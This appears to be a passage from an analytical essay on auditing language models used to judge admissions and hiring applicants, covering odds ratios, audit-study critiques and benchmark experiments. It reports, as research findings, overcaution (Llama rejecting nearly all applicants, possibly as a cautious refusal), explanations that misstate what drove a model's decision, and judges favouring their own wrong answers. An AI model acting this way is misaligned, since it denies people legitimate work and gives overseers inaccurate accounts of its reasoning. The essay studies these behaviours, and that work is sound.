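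*Logistic regression: Why we often can do what we think we can do* (Buis, 2015), a reply to Mood, defends many of the comparisons Mood warns against. The disagreement matters more when a researcher uses the odds ratio to infer how strongly a model weighs the cue than when the question is only how the observed odds differ between two groups, since those odds are facts about the decisions.

Mood suggests averaging the change in probability over all the people in the data. In another of her artificial examples, adding an unrelated predictor raises the odds ratio from 1.87 to 2.73 but leaves the average change in probability almost the same (0.143 and 0.142). For an admissions audit, this average is close to the percentage-point gap and has the same weakness of changing with the cutoff. An auditor comparing several models needs both the admit rates and the cue's worth in units of merit.

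### The same problem with human employers

Economists encountered these difficulties in audits of people. In a traditional hiring audit, researchers send pairs of trained testers, one white and one Black, to apply for the same jobs with similar qualifications. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) reviewed 583 such audits in Chicago, Washington and Denver. Employers treated both testers the same in 75–87% of cases, and Heckman saw little evidence of widespread discrimination.

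But in most of those cases neither tester got a job. In Washington this happened in 141 of 241 audits. A double rejection is as uninformative about bias as a zero gap from a model whose cutoff is too high. When only one Washington tester got the job, it was the white tester in 46 of 60 cases. The pattern was similar but weaker in Chicago, where the white tester got the job in 19 of 28 such cases, and reversed in Denver, where the white tester got it in 7 of 19.

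Heckman developed a more fundamental objection with the economist Peter Siegelman. An employer hires an applicant whose expected productivity exceeds some threshold, but productivity depends partly on qualities that the researchers don't control. Even if two groups average the same on these qualities, one group may vary more. An employer who applies the same threshold to everyone will then hire the groups at different rates.

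Suppose the unobserved part has a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B, the ratio in Heckman's example. If the researchers give all applicants visible qualifications 1 unit below the threshold, the employer hires only those whose unobserved part is unusually good. Such applicants are more common in group B, so the employer hires 25% of group B and 16% of group A. If the visible qualifications are 1 unit above the threshold, the employer rejects only those whose unobserved part is unusually bad. These applicants are also more common in group B, so the employer hires 75% of group B and 84% of group A.

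The employer has no preference in either case, but the audit shows gaps of about nine points in opposite directions. The direction depends on how good the researchers made their applicants, which Heckman notes is "rarely reported". Using written applications instead of live testers does not solve the problem, because employers can still assume that one group varies more than the other in whatever the résumé omits.

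Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, gives a regression method for separating a preference from a difference in spread, provided that the fictitious applicants differ in quality. If the hidden part of quality varies more in one group, a visible qualification will have less influence on who gets hired from that group. Comparing the qualification's effect in the two groups therefore gives the ratio of their hidden spreads, which the regression can then account for. The method assumes that the hidden part follows a bell curve and that employers value the qualification equally in both groups. Researchers can test the second assumption if there are several qualifications, since they should all give the same ratio.

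Neumark applied the method to an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers résumés with typically white or typically Black names. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Neumark estimated that the hidden part varied 1.15 to 1.37 times as much for Black applicants as for white applicants, which helped Black applicants because most applicants were below the threshold. Correcting for this increased the estimated penalty for a Black name from about 3 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6. However, the difference in variation was not statistically significant, so the correction may not have been necessary.

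Other experiments gave mixed results. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, reanalyzed the ten studies that had suitable data. The evidence of housing discrimination remained, but just over half the hiring estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Carlsson, Fumarco and Rooth (2014), in *Does the design of correspondence studies influence the measurement of discrimination?*, also found that the critique matters in practice. The correction makes estimates much less precise, so a loss of significance does not prove that discrimination is absent. In Neumark's analysis of the résumé experiment, the standard error rose from 0.6–0.7 points to about 4.

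An auditor of language models can easily meet Neumark's main requirement by generating applicants across the full range of merit and estimating the slope b separately with and without the cue. The equal-value assumption is less certain to hold. A model might give less weight to a first-generation applicant's grades or compare them with a lower standard, and Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether their models change their GPA and SAT benchmarks with an applicant's background. If the models do, different slopes would not imply different hidden spreads. Plotting the yes rate against merit for each group doesn't require this assumption and shows the merit levels at which the gap appears.

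### Cause or harm

Whether to correct for these effects depends on the purpose of the audit. Neumark argues for isolating the preference. As far as he knows, legal scholars do not regard unequal treatment based on different spreads as discrimination. He also regards the effect of different spreads in an experiment as largely an artifact, because researchers give their applicants a narrower range of qualifications than real applicants have. A preference, however, should carry over from the experiment to real hiring.

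A researcher who wants to know whether training has made an evaluator model prejudiced must likewise separate ignorance of the scale from a preference. A gap caused by the wrong SAT range will change once the prompt gives the right one, and it would also differ at a college with stronger or weaker applicants. A single figure that combines the two causes would therefore be a poor predictor of what the model will do elsewhere.

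Someone deciding whether to use the model at a particular college has reason to count both the effect of misread scores and the effect of prejudice, because an applicant whom the model rejects for either reason loses the place. If most of the college's real applicants fall within the range where the error matters, its effect is no longer an artifact of the experiment. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023), a survey of economic theories, defines discrimination broadly enough to include some of these cases. Its definition covers different treatment of "ostensibly" equal people based only on their observable identities, whatever the motive. But Onuchic also stresses that researchers must specify in what ways people have to be equal. A wrong SAT range that disadvantages poorer students without reference to their identity would fall outside the definition, however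 much harm it did.

Decisions alone cannot always reveal the cause. In the formula, adding 0.7 for applicants with a fee waiver has the same effect as subtracting 0.7 from their cutoff. A model that gives these applicants a bonus would therefore accept and reject the same people as a model that lowers their cutoff based on their group's average score. Even with unlimited data, auditors could not distinguish the two models without also changing the information the models have about that average or asking the models about it.

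An audit of causes needs matched profiles over a wide range of merit, while an audit of harm needs a pool like the college's own, including the real differences between groups. In the earlier example of twenty applicants, matched pairs alone would have missed the harm that the wrong cutoff did to those with waivers.

A college that finds harm must identify the cause before choosing a correction, and the same correction can affect two models differently. In the complaints audit, rewriting every complaint in a standard style reduced the gaps between groups for GPT-4o mini but reversed two of them for another model, Jev. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* therefore recommends repeating the full audit after any correction.

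## What the models that passed went on to decide

A model that can state the range of the SAT may not use that range when judging an applicant. Its decisions are better evidence of the benchmarks it applies, because the applicants it admits and rejects show roughly where its cutoff is. All four models in the admissions study passed the same check, but their decisions differed so much that they can't all have applied the same standard.

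### Admit rates by tier

Nghiem and colleagues found that when the prompt left out a college's exact acceptance rate, Gemma and Qwen admitted fewer than 15% of applicants to top-tier colleges, in line with the range stated for that tier. Mistral admitted over 40%, and Llama rejected nearly everyone. The models admitted more applicants to less selective colleges, but Gemma admitted 74.2% to third-tier colleges, well above the 30–50% range given in the prompt.

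If admission depended on the SAT alone and the synthetic applicants' scores followed the same bell curve as before, admitting 15% would require a cutoff of about 1410, admitting 40% a cutoff of about 1250, and admitting 74.2% a cutoff of about 1070. The decisions also depended on grades, activities and background, so these cutoffs are only rough equivalents. But they suggest that Mistral's standard for the most selective colleges was not far above the average applicant.

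The regression results show how much each model lowered its standard between the top tier and the third. Dividing the log odds ratio for tier by the log odds ratio for merit expresses this change in fifths of the merit index.

| Model | Admit rate, top tier | Odds ratio, third tier against top tier | Odds ratio per fifth of merit | Drop in cutoff, in fifths of merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | under 15% | 44.84 | 2.73 | 3.8 |
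| Qwen | under 15% | 10.40 | 2.45 | 2.6 |
| Mistral | over 40% | 15.30 | 2.94 | 2.5 |

Llama has no odds ratios for these decisions. The top fifth of applicants is only four steps above the bottom fifth, so Gemma's drop of 3.8 steps covers almost the whole range. Mistral's standard fell about as much as Qwen's, but from a much lower starting point.

A model could respond to the tiers without knowing anything about the colleges, since the prompt stated the range. Differences between colleges in the same tier are more informative, because those prompts differed mainly in the college's name. For Gemma, a college one standard deviation above its tier's average had 1.8 times the usual odds of admission, compared with about 1.5 times for Mistral and Qwen. The names therefore affected the decisions, but the published results do not show whether the models were stricter at colleges that are harder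 to get into.

### Comparing first-generation shares

Nghiem and colleagues also compared the models' choices with real entering classes. They found figures for the share of first-generation students at 47 of the 60 colleges, using the class of 2028 or the latest year available. The table gives the average difference between each model's figure and the real one, in percentage points, and the correlation between them across colleges.

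| Model | Average error, one-word answers | Average error, with explanations | Correlation, one-word answers | Correlation, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.2 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | 10.5 | 8.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Qwen | 8.1 | 5.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama | 21.3 | 10.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The match is poor. The real share at top-tier colleges is typically 15–25%, so guessing 20% for each would typically be off by at most 5 points. With only 47 colleges, a correlation of 0.2 is also compatible with no relationship (the 95% interval is about −0.1 to 0.5).

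However, a model that knew the benchmarks perfectly might also do badly on this comparison. Real colleges differ in their first-generation shares partly because different students apply to them. The experiment removed that source of variation by giving every college similar applicants.

The models' figure may not measure the same thing as the colleges' figure either. Nghiem and colleagues describe it as "the proportion of first-gen admits among all synthetic profiles". Taken literally, this is the number of first-generation students admitted divided by the number of all applicants. If a model admitted 1,000 of 10,000 applicants and 600 of them were first-generation students, the figure would be 6%, even though they made up 60% of the admitted group. Llama's error of 21.3 points fits this reading, because a model that admits almost nobody would have a figure near zero and an error close to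 the average real share. Under this reading, a model could reduce its error just by admitting more people.

Nghiem and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not one-to-one, because the real figures describe students who enrolled, whereas the models only decide whom to admit, and admitted students can go elsewhere. At Amherst College, a small top-tier college, 25% of those admitted to the class of 2029 were the first in their family to attend a four-year college, according to The Amherst Student's *College Publishes Admissions Statistics for Class of 2029*. Among those who enrolled, 21% were first-generation students, the newspaper reported in *College Releases First-Year Class Data After One-Month Delay*. That 4-point difference is about half of Gemma's or Qwen's average error with one-word answers.

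### Two applicants to Amherst

Nghiem and colleagues print two synthetic applications to Amherst, with each model's decision and explanation. The first applicant is a first-generation student from a public school who is eligible for a fee waiver. This applicant has a GPA of 4.17, an SAT score of 1247 and one extracurricular activity, with a leadership role and an award. The second attends a private school and is neither a first-generation student nor eligible for a fee waiver. This applicant has a GPA of 3.73, an SAT score of 1139, four activities and three awards. Both are in the second-lowest fifth of the merit index.

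| Model | Decision on the 1247 | Description of the score | Decision on the 1139 | Description of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | admit | "competitive" | reject | "respectable" |
| Mistral | admit | part of a "strong academic record" | reject | "good" |
| Qwen | admit | "strong" | admit | "high" |
| Llama | reject | "respectable" | reject | "respectable" |

The study's acceptance rates are for the 2021–22 school year. The class that entered Amherst in fall 2021 had an average SAT score of 1486, according to Amherst College's *FCAFA Proceedings* (2021), the minutes of a committee on admission and financial aid. College Factual, a website that compiles college data, gives that year's middle ranges as 680–760 for reading and writing and 690–790 for mathematics. The lower ends add up to 1370, so anyone with a total of 1247 scored below the middle range in at least one section.

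For fall 2022, Amherst College reported that the middle half of its entering students' total SAT scores ran from 1450 to 1550. Of the students who submitted scores, 10% had between 1200 and 1399, and none had less than 1200. For fall 2023, it reported that 24% had between 1200 and 1399 and 6% had less than 1200, but also that the middle half ran from 1480 to 1550. At least one of the 2023 figures must be wrong, because 30% of students can't be below 1400 if only a quarter are below 1480.

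A 1247 is therefore a low but possible score for Amherst. Nationally it is a good score, higher than those of more than three-quarters of test takers, so Gemma may have had the scale right but compared the score with the wrong group. The knowledge check could not have exposed that mistake.

Admitting the first applicant is easier to defend than calling the score competitive. Only 40% of Amherst's fall 2022 entrants submitted SAT scores, and students with low scores have reason to withhold them, so the published range probably overstates the scores of the whole class. That year the college rated test scores as merely "considered" and first-generation status as "important". An admissions officer could have recognized that the score was low and admitted the student for other reasons.

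Qwen's decision on the second applicant is harder to defend. Qwen described an SAT score of 1139 as high and admitted the applicant, although none of the fall 2022 entrants who submitted SAT scores had one that low. Its overall admit rate for top-tier colleges still looked appropriate, so a model can admit about the right number of applicants while misjudging individual scores. Two examples aren't enough to tell how often this happens.

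A model's explanation is also not a reliable account of how it reached a decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 judged two loan applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same ratio. Gemma may likewise have called the score of 1247 competitive because it was going to admit the applicant. Repeating the request with only the score changed would be a better test of Gemma's benchmark.

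### Reasons other than a wrong benchmark

Nghiem and colleagues suggest that Llama's rejections may be a form of refusal by a model trained to be cautious about sensitive decisions. Ignorance probably does not explain them. When the researchers asked for a short explanation, Llama began to admit shares of applicants that suited each tier, and its odds of admission were 14 times higher in the third tier than in the top one. The new request contained no information about the SAT or the colleges, so Llama must already have had some idea of their standards. Question format may also have contributed, since Llama 3.1 gave many more negative answers to yes-or-no questions in Braun's experiments.

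Mistral could be applying a lenient standard rather than underestimating Amherst's usual scores, since either can lead to the same decisions. Asking it for Amherst's middle range of scores would help to distinguish the two. If it gave the correct range and still admitted 40% of applicants, leniency would be the more likely cause.

The wording of the prompt had little effect within the study. Variation between the three versions had a standard deviation of about 0.1 in log-odds, or roughly 10% in the odds. The order of the details mattered slightly more for Gemma and Mistral, changing the odds by up to 25%. But the three versions were very similar, and all told the model not to make assumptions about missing information. Nghiem and colleagues meant information about the applicant. A model that took the instruction more broadly might also have ignored what it knew about Amherst students' scores,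 since the profile did not mention them.

All four models were compressed to four bits per parameter, which may have made their judgments less accurate, especially in close cases. This shared compression doesn't readily explain why the models differed so much, although some may tolerate it better than others. Running a sample of the profiles through the uncompressed models would show how much compression affected the judgments.

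### Recovering a standard from decisions

Nghiem and colleagues do not establish whether the models change their GPA and SAT benchmarks from tier to tier. The drop in the merit cutoff is not enough to show this, because the merit index also includes extracurricular achievements. A model could require more leadership roles at top-tier colleges while applying the same SAT standard everywhere.

A factorial design can separate these standards. The researcher chooses a few values for each attribute and creates a profile for every combination. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to software developers on a European freelance marketplace. It paired 10,800 freelancer profiles with 16 project descriptions and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate the probability of hiring three times for each of the 172,800 pairs, on a scale from 0 to 10.

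The freelancers' daily rates were €300, €350, €400, €450 or €500. Each rate appeared with every combination of the other attributes, so the group charging €300 was otherwise the same as the group charging €400. The difference between their average scores is therefore the effect of the rate. In real data, cheaper freelancers might also have less experience, which would make the two effects hard to separate. Hoffmann and colleagues used a regression to estimate all the effects together, and the sum of the separate effects accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

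All the projects offered €400 a day. Gemini treated this rate as a target, giving its highest scores to freelancers who asked for exactly that and taking off between 0.3 and 0.6 points for rates on either side. If it had treated €400 as the most a client would pay, cheaper freelancers would have scored at least as well. The projects also asked for at least five years of experience, which Gemini treated as a minimum. It took off 2.25 points for having only one year but added just 0.07 for having nine.

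One of its explanations was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", even though every profile stated the freelancer's experience. Hoffmann and colleagues note that asking for the probability of hiring may also have led the model to consider whether the freelancer would accept the job. They tested one model, with prompts in French, so other models may interpret pay differently.

The same method would work for admissions. Seven SAT scores from 1000 to 1600, five GPAs and three levels of extracurricular activity, with and without first-generation status and with and without a fee waiver, make 420 profiles. Pairing each profile with all 60 colleges would take 25,200 prompts per model, about 2% of the prompts each model answered in the main audit. The model's implicit SAT cutoff for a college is the score at which it starts to admit more than half of the profiles, and a researcher could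 compare that cutoff with the college's published range. If the cutoff were 1200 for both Amherst and the University of Texas at Austin, the model would not be adjusting its SAT standard to the college.

Computing the cutoff separately for each group would show whether the standard also depends on the applicant's background. In the hiring study, having an Arabic man's name instead of a European man's had almost no effect on the average score. But the penalty for too little experience was about 3% smaller for freelancers with Arabic names. An audit that compared only average scores would have missed this difference.

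A factorial design produces some odd applicants, such as one with a perfect SAT score and very low grades, and a model may react to the odd combination itself. The design also can't identify a cutoff for a model that rejects everyone, unless the model scores applicants, as Gemini did.

### Audits of newer models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven newer models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, for influences on admissions decisions that the models did not cite in their reasoning. They used 1,500 synthetic applications with academic records and personal statements, and created pairs that differed in one characteristic. Four models favored applicants from racial or ethnic minorities, by 2.6 to 5.8 percentage points, and three favored women, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. Grok 4.1 Fast had no such hidden preferences, mainly because it tended to mention demographic details openly.

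The prompt described the college only as highly selective, so each model had to set its own admission standard. The gaps alone do not show what that standard was. Arcuschin and colleagues have released the applications and raw results, which other researchers could use to estimate how each model's admit rate changes with academic record.

Some programs already use language models to review real applications. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes a system that scores and ranks applicants to an undergraduate research program. A coordinator checks the evidence for each score and makes every selection decision. The system's developers have not yet formally audited it for fairness across groups of applicants.

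## Experiments that give the evaluator the benchmark

A researcher who suspects that a model doesn't know a benchmark can state it in the prompt instead of asking the model about it. If the decisions then change, the measured bias depended at least partly on the prompt's content. But the model may treat the stated figure as an instruction as well as a fact, and the admissions study shows how hard it is to tell the two apart.

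### Stating the exact acceptance rate

The two versions of the admissions prompt differed in more than one detail. One described the college as "highly selective", "selective" or "moderately selective" and gave the range of acceptance rates for that tier. The other replaced both with the college's exact rate. For the University of Texas at Austin, the first version gave a range of 30–50% and the second gave a rate of 32%.

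Nghiem and colleagues report that this change cut Gemma's admit rate for third-tier colleges from 74.2% to 33.3%. Mistral became only slightly stricter and still admitted at least 40% of applicants to top-tier colleges, while Qwen became slightly more lenient in the less selective tiers.

The table covers all the models except Llama, which again rejected nearly everyone. It shows how the effects of the two strongest cues changed, and the last two columns give each cue's effect in fifths of the merit index, calculated as before.

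| Model and cue | Odds ratio, range stated | Odds ratio, exact rate stated | Worth in fifths of merit, range stated | Worth in fifths of merit, exact rate stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fee waiver | 2.25 | 4.15 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma, first-generation | 1.89 | 3.12 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Mistral, fee waiver | 2.04 | 2.42 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Mistral, first-generation | 5.75 | 5.97 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen, fee waiver | 1.86 | 1.59 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
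| Qwen, first-generation | 10.30 | 6.96 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Chance does not explain the larger changes. The 95% interval for Gemma's fee-waiver odds ratio was 2.2–2.3 when the prompt gave the range and 4.1–4.2 when it gave the exact rate. For an applicant with a 20% chance of admission without a waiver, an odds ratio of 2.25 means a 36% chance with one, and an odds ratio of 4.15 means a 51% chance. A waiver had about the same weight in Gemma's and Qwen's decisions with the range, but about three times as much weight in Gemma's as in Qwen's with the exact rate. The results also changed in merit units, so rescaling by the regression does not alone explain the changes in the odds ratios.

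If the cue had the same weight for every applicant, a stricter cutoff would leave the odds ratio unchanged. One possible explanation for the change is that the weight varies with merit. A regression estimates the cue's effect mainly from applicants near the cutoff, because the cue rarely changes the outcome for anyone else. Suppose a model gives a fee waiver little weight when an applicant's record is weak and a lot when it is strong. With a lenient cutoff, the borderline applicants have weak records and the odds ratio is small. A stricter cutoff makes stronger applicants borderline, so the odds ratio rises even though the waiver's weight for each applicant stays the same.

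All three models fit this pattern. The odds ratios rose for Gemma and Mistral, which became stricter, and fell for Qwen, which became more lenient. Three models are too few to confirm the explanation, and Qwen's ratio for first-generation status fell sharply even though its leniency changed only slightly. Gemma did strongly favor low-SES applicants among those with the best records. When the prompt gave the exact rate, Gemma admitted 27% of top-tier applicants who were in the highest fifth for merit and the lowest fifth for SES, more than four times the share it admitted from the highest fifth for SES. A researcher could test the explanation by estimating each cue's effect separately at each level of merit from the published data.

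The experiment does not show that Gemma had lacked information about the acceptance rates. The original prompt already included the 30–50% acceptance range for third-tier colleges, so the exact rate added little. It may have worked instead as an instruction to admit about a third of applicants. Removing the words "moderately selective", which might suggest a lenient college, could also have affected the result.

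There is some evidence that the models responded to individual rates. In Mistral's decisions, the standard deviation between colleges in the same tier rose from 0.38 to 0.47 in log-odds when the prompt gave exact rates. The figures for Gemma and Qwen are less reliable because the paper reports identical values for the two models in that condition, including those for prompt wording and the order of details, which looks like a copying error.

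Every stated rate was true, so the results can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the college's name. Researchers could separate them by assigning rates at random, so that some prompts gave Yale a rate of 33%. To separate the effect of knowledge from that of strictness, they could compare two other prompts. One would tell the model to admit about one applicant in three without attributing that rate to the college. The other would give the middle range of SAT scores among the college's students, which describes a standard without setting a quota. If the first prompt reproduced Gemma's higher odds ratios, strictness would be enough to explain them.

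### Local averages for admission officers

A randomized trial with human evaluators comes closer to supplying only a benchmark, because the added figures did not suggest how many applicants to accept. In *Contextualizing the SAT*, Bastedo, Glasener and colleagues (2019) asked 321 admission officers at selective US colleges to read four fictitious applications each, two from low-SES families and two from high-SES families, and recommend a decision on each. They randomly chose 162 officers to see the median SAT section scores at each applicant's high school and in her ZIP code. The other 159 saw only the applicant's own scores.

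The files depended on how selective the officer's college was. In the files for the most selective colleges, one low-SES applicant scored 1970 out of 2400 on the SAT, and the section medians at her school added up to 1320. A high-SES applicant scored 2140, and her school's medians added up to 1790. The researchers expected the medians to help the low-SES applicants, whose scores were further above their schools' medians, and to make no difference to the high-SES applicants.

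Officers who saw the medians recommended accepting both the low-SES and the high-SES applicants more often. The estimated increases were 8 and 9 percentage points for the two low-SES applicants and 5 and 11 points for the two high-SES applicants. When Bastedo and colleagues analyzed all four applicants together, the odds of a recommendation to accept were 2.44 times as high with the medians as without them.

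The combined odds ratio of 2.44 is larger than any of the four separate ones, which range from 1.33 to 1.76. The combined regression accounts for how lenient each officer was, which raises the odds ratio considerably because officers differed so much. A standard approximation for removing this effect lowers the ratio to about 1.5, in line with the separate results.

The evidence is weaker than the combined figure might suggest, because none of the four separate odds ratios reaches the usual 5% significance level, although the combined one does. The researchers used a 10% level because the sample was modest and the intervention cheap. It is also unclear whether the medians helped one group more. The odds ratio for the medians was 0.89 times as large for low-SES applicants as for high-SES ones, with a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 1.8, which is wide enough to include a substantial advantage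 for either group.

Bastedo and colleagues suggest that officers may prefer applicants from schools with high averages. Another possible explanation is the choice of applicants. In the example above, the low-SES applicant scored 650 points above her school's medians and the high-SES applicant scored 350 points above hers, so the new information favored both. A fuller test would include applicants who scored below their school's median, since knowing the median should make them look worse.

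The officers could also recommend as many acceptances as they liked. A college with a fixed number of places can't do that, so the medians would affect its decisions only if they changed the ranking of applicants. An evaluator model that judges one applicant per prompt has no limit on acceptances either, so an audit should check whether a new benchmark changes the order of applicants or only raises all their chances.

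Every file in both groups already gave the parents' education and the high school's graduation rate, and about two-thirds of the officers said they read test scores differently for students from low-income families or poorly resourced schools. The exact medians still affected their recommendations, so having the figures for a particular school was evidently more useful than knowing that schools differ. An evaluator model that correctly answers a general question about SAT averages might likewise decide differently if its prompt included the average for the applicant's school.

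### Correct answers for models that grade text

Researchers also use language models to grade written answers, where a reference answer showing a correct response can serve as the benchmark. *No Free Labels* (2025) tested how much such references help. The study collected 1,200 answers by six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and human analysts marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges. The researchers measured the judges' agreement with the analysts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

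The judges had answered the same questions, so the researchers could check whether each judge knew the answer to each one. A human-written reference generally made no significant difference to a judge's grading of questions it had answered correctly, but the type of reference mattered a great deal for those it had answered incorrectly. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references, its kappa for choosing the better of two answers dropped from 0.78 to 0.14 on questions it had got wrong. Giving a correct reference to Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could improve the grading more than replacing it with GPT-4o.

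This is stronger evidence for checking knowledge than the admissions study, because the check and the task involved the same question. A judge that can't solve a problem has little basis for grading a solution to it, whereas naming the SAT's range is only a small part of judging an applicant.

Human-written references also reduced the judges' apparent favoritism toward their own answers. The judges accepted their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models, and the difference was especially large when they had no reference or used their own answer as one. Some of this apparent favoritism may have come from a lack of knowledge, since a judge that made an error when answering a question may well make the same error when grading it.

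When the researchers edited the references to make them incorrect, the judges rejected many correct answers and did worse than with no reference. Reference answers to unrelated questions did less damage. The prompt said that the reference was always correct, so a judge that marked down a correct answer was partly following instructions. GPT-4o sometimes overruled an incorrect reference. In one case, the reference confused annuities with individual retirement accounts, and GPT-4o noted the error and accepted the correct answer.

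*No Free Labels* examined 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used set of test questions, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. GPT-4o's reference answers worked nearly as well as human ones once people had confirmed that they were right, so correctness mattered more than human authorship. An admissions auditor could therefore let a model look up each college's SAT range, as long as a person checks the figures before they go into the prompts.

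Many tasks have no single correct answer, so a grader needs criteria instead. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a set of long financial tasks for AI systems, giving a model judge a rubric of such criteria raised the correlation between its scores and those of human experts from 0.204 to 0.627. Someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for scoring quality, so a better prompt might have narrowed the difference.

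### Examples with known grades

Criteria can still leave unclear how good something must be to earn a particular grade. A few graded examples can show what each grade requires. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) tested this on collections of search results that trained human assessors had graded by how well each result answered a query. Most of the collections used a scale from 0 for an irrelevant passage to 3 for one devoted to the exact answer.

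In the researchers' main method, a language model writes three short programs for each query, and these programs, rather than the model, grade all the passages. The model receives the official definition of each grade, the usual share of passages with that grade and some examples from other queries. The researchers then also gave the model up to 16 passages that assessors had graded for the query in question.

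On the three collections used to develop and pilot the method, 16 examples raised agreement with the assessors by 0.096 to 0.166 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. More than half of the gain came from the first four examples, one for each grade. Without examples, the programs graded too high by 0.01 to 0.12 of a grade on average, and the examples removed most of this bias. Agichtein and colleagues suggest that the definitions alone had not shown where the assessors drew the lines between grades.

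The examples have to include every grade on the scale. When the researchers instead used the three passages that best matched the words of the query, agreement barely changed, probably because those passages did not include all the grades. For an admissions model, this suggests showing applicants from both sides of a college's cutoff rather than a few outstanding ones. But choosing one example per grade requires knowing the grades in advance. A college can use its past decisions, but an outside auditor may not have them.

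Language models that graded the passages directly gained less from the same examples. Their agreement rose by 0.035 to 0.107 on the three development and pilot collections. In two collections of longer documents, 16 examples did not help Claude Sonnet 5.5 when it graded documents in batches. On the pilot collection, Sonnet's grades were still 0.16 to 0.25 of a grade too high on average after it saw the examples, compared with 0.03 for the programs' grades. Agichtein and colleagues suspect that the programs did better because they turned the examples into explicit rules and applied them the same way to every passage.

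A balanced set of examples can also mislead a model about how common each grade is. In one collection, only 3.5% of the documents used for evaluation were relevant, but an average of 9 of the 16 examples per query were. Small classifiers trained on those examples labeled far too many documents as relevant. An admissions model that sees eight admitted and eight rejected applicants might infer that a college accepts half its applicants. Stating the real acceptance rate next to the examples could correct this, but would bring back the problem of the model treating the figure as an instruction.

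### Supplying the benchmark or testing for it

Stating the benchmark in the prompt is a more direct answer than a knowledge check to the objection that the model did not know it. If every prompt gives the range and the college's typical scores, the result cannot easily be explained by the model not knowing these figures or failing to recall them. The model could still ignore them, as Mistral seems largely to have done with the acceptance rates.

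The result then applies to a model that has the figures. If a college uses the same model with a prompt that omits them, the audit may describe a bias that its applicants do not face. For example, Gemma's odds ratio for fee waivers was 4.15 when the prompt gave exact acceptance rates, but 2.25 when it gave only the range for the college's tier. For a system already in use, the auditor should start with the college's own prompt, even if it omits information a careful evaluator would want. For a system still in development, the college can add the benchmark to the prompt and have the auditor test that version.

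Someone also has to decide which benchmark to supply. The Amherst applicant's score of 1247 would look strong beside the national average but weak beside the scores of Amherst's entering students. Both comparisons are accurate, but putting only one in the prompt favors a particular view of merit. A knowledge check avoids this choice because it leaves the decision prompt unchanged. When the model is meant to apply a college's policy, the college should choose the comparison, and the auditor should report it with the results.

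Asking the questions first and then running the audit with and without the benchmark gives more information than either method alone. If a model fails the questions and a gap between groups shrinks once the prompt supplies the answers, ignorance is a plausible cause of the gap. If the model passes and supplying the answers changes nothing, ignorance is unlikely to explain any remaining gap. A model that passes but still changes its decisions is harder to interpret, because it may not have used the benchmark until the prompt supplied it, or it may have treated the figure as an instruction. Gemma would be such a case if it could already give the colleges' acceptance rates, but the knowledge check covered only SAT scores and grades.

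## Experiments on stating a standard and applying it

Outside admissions, researchers have measured how often language models state a standard correctly and then fail to apply it. At least in small and older models, this happens often enough that stating a standard correctly is weak evidence that the model will apply it correctly.

### Why short tests work for people

Teachers judge whether a student understands an idea by asking a few questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is usually reasonable. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If people misunderstand an idea in only a few predictable ways, a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of those misunderstandings.

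The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that maps each definition or example to 1 if it is valid under that interpretation and 0 otherwise. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. This guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h, so a language model with an interpretation that no person would hold might answer the keystone questions correctly and still misapply the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

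The GPA questions in the admissions check rely on a similar assumption. A pass shows that the model's cutoff for a "good" GPA is between 3.0 and 4.0 only if its ratings never get worse as the GPA rises. This is safe to assume of a person who knows what a GPA is, but a model that rated 3.0 as mediocre, 3.5 as poor and 4.0 as good would also pass. Without the assumption, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible answer patterns instead of 21, and the expected pattern doesn't show how the model rates GPAs between the ones tested.

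Mancoridis and colleagues also distinguish concepts, which consist of rules that apply to many cases, from single facts, such as the year Abraham Lincoln was born. By this distinction, the SAT's score range is a fact, but answering "Is 3.0 a good GPA?" requires the model to apply a concept to a case, which is closer to what an evaluator does with an applicant.

### Defining a concept and using it

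Mancoridis and colleagues tested how often models can define a concept but fail to apply it. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2%.

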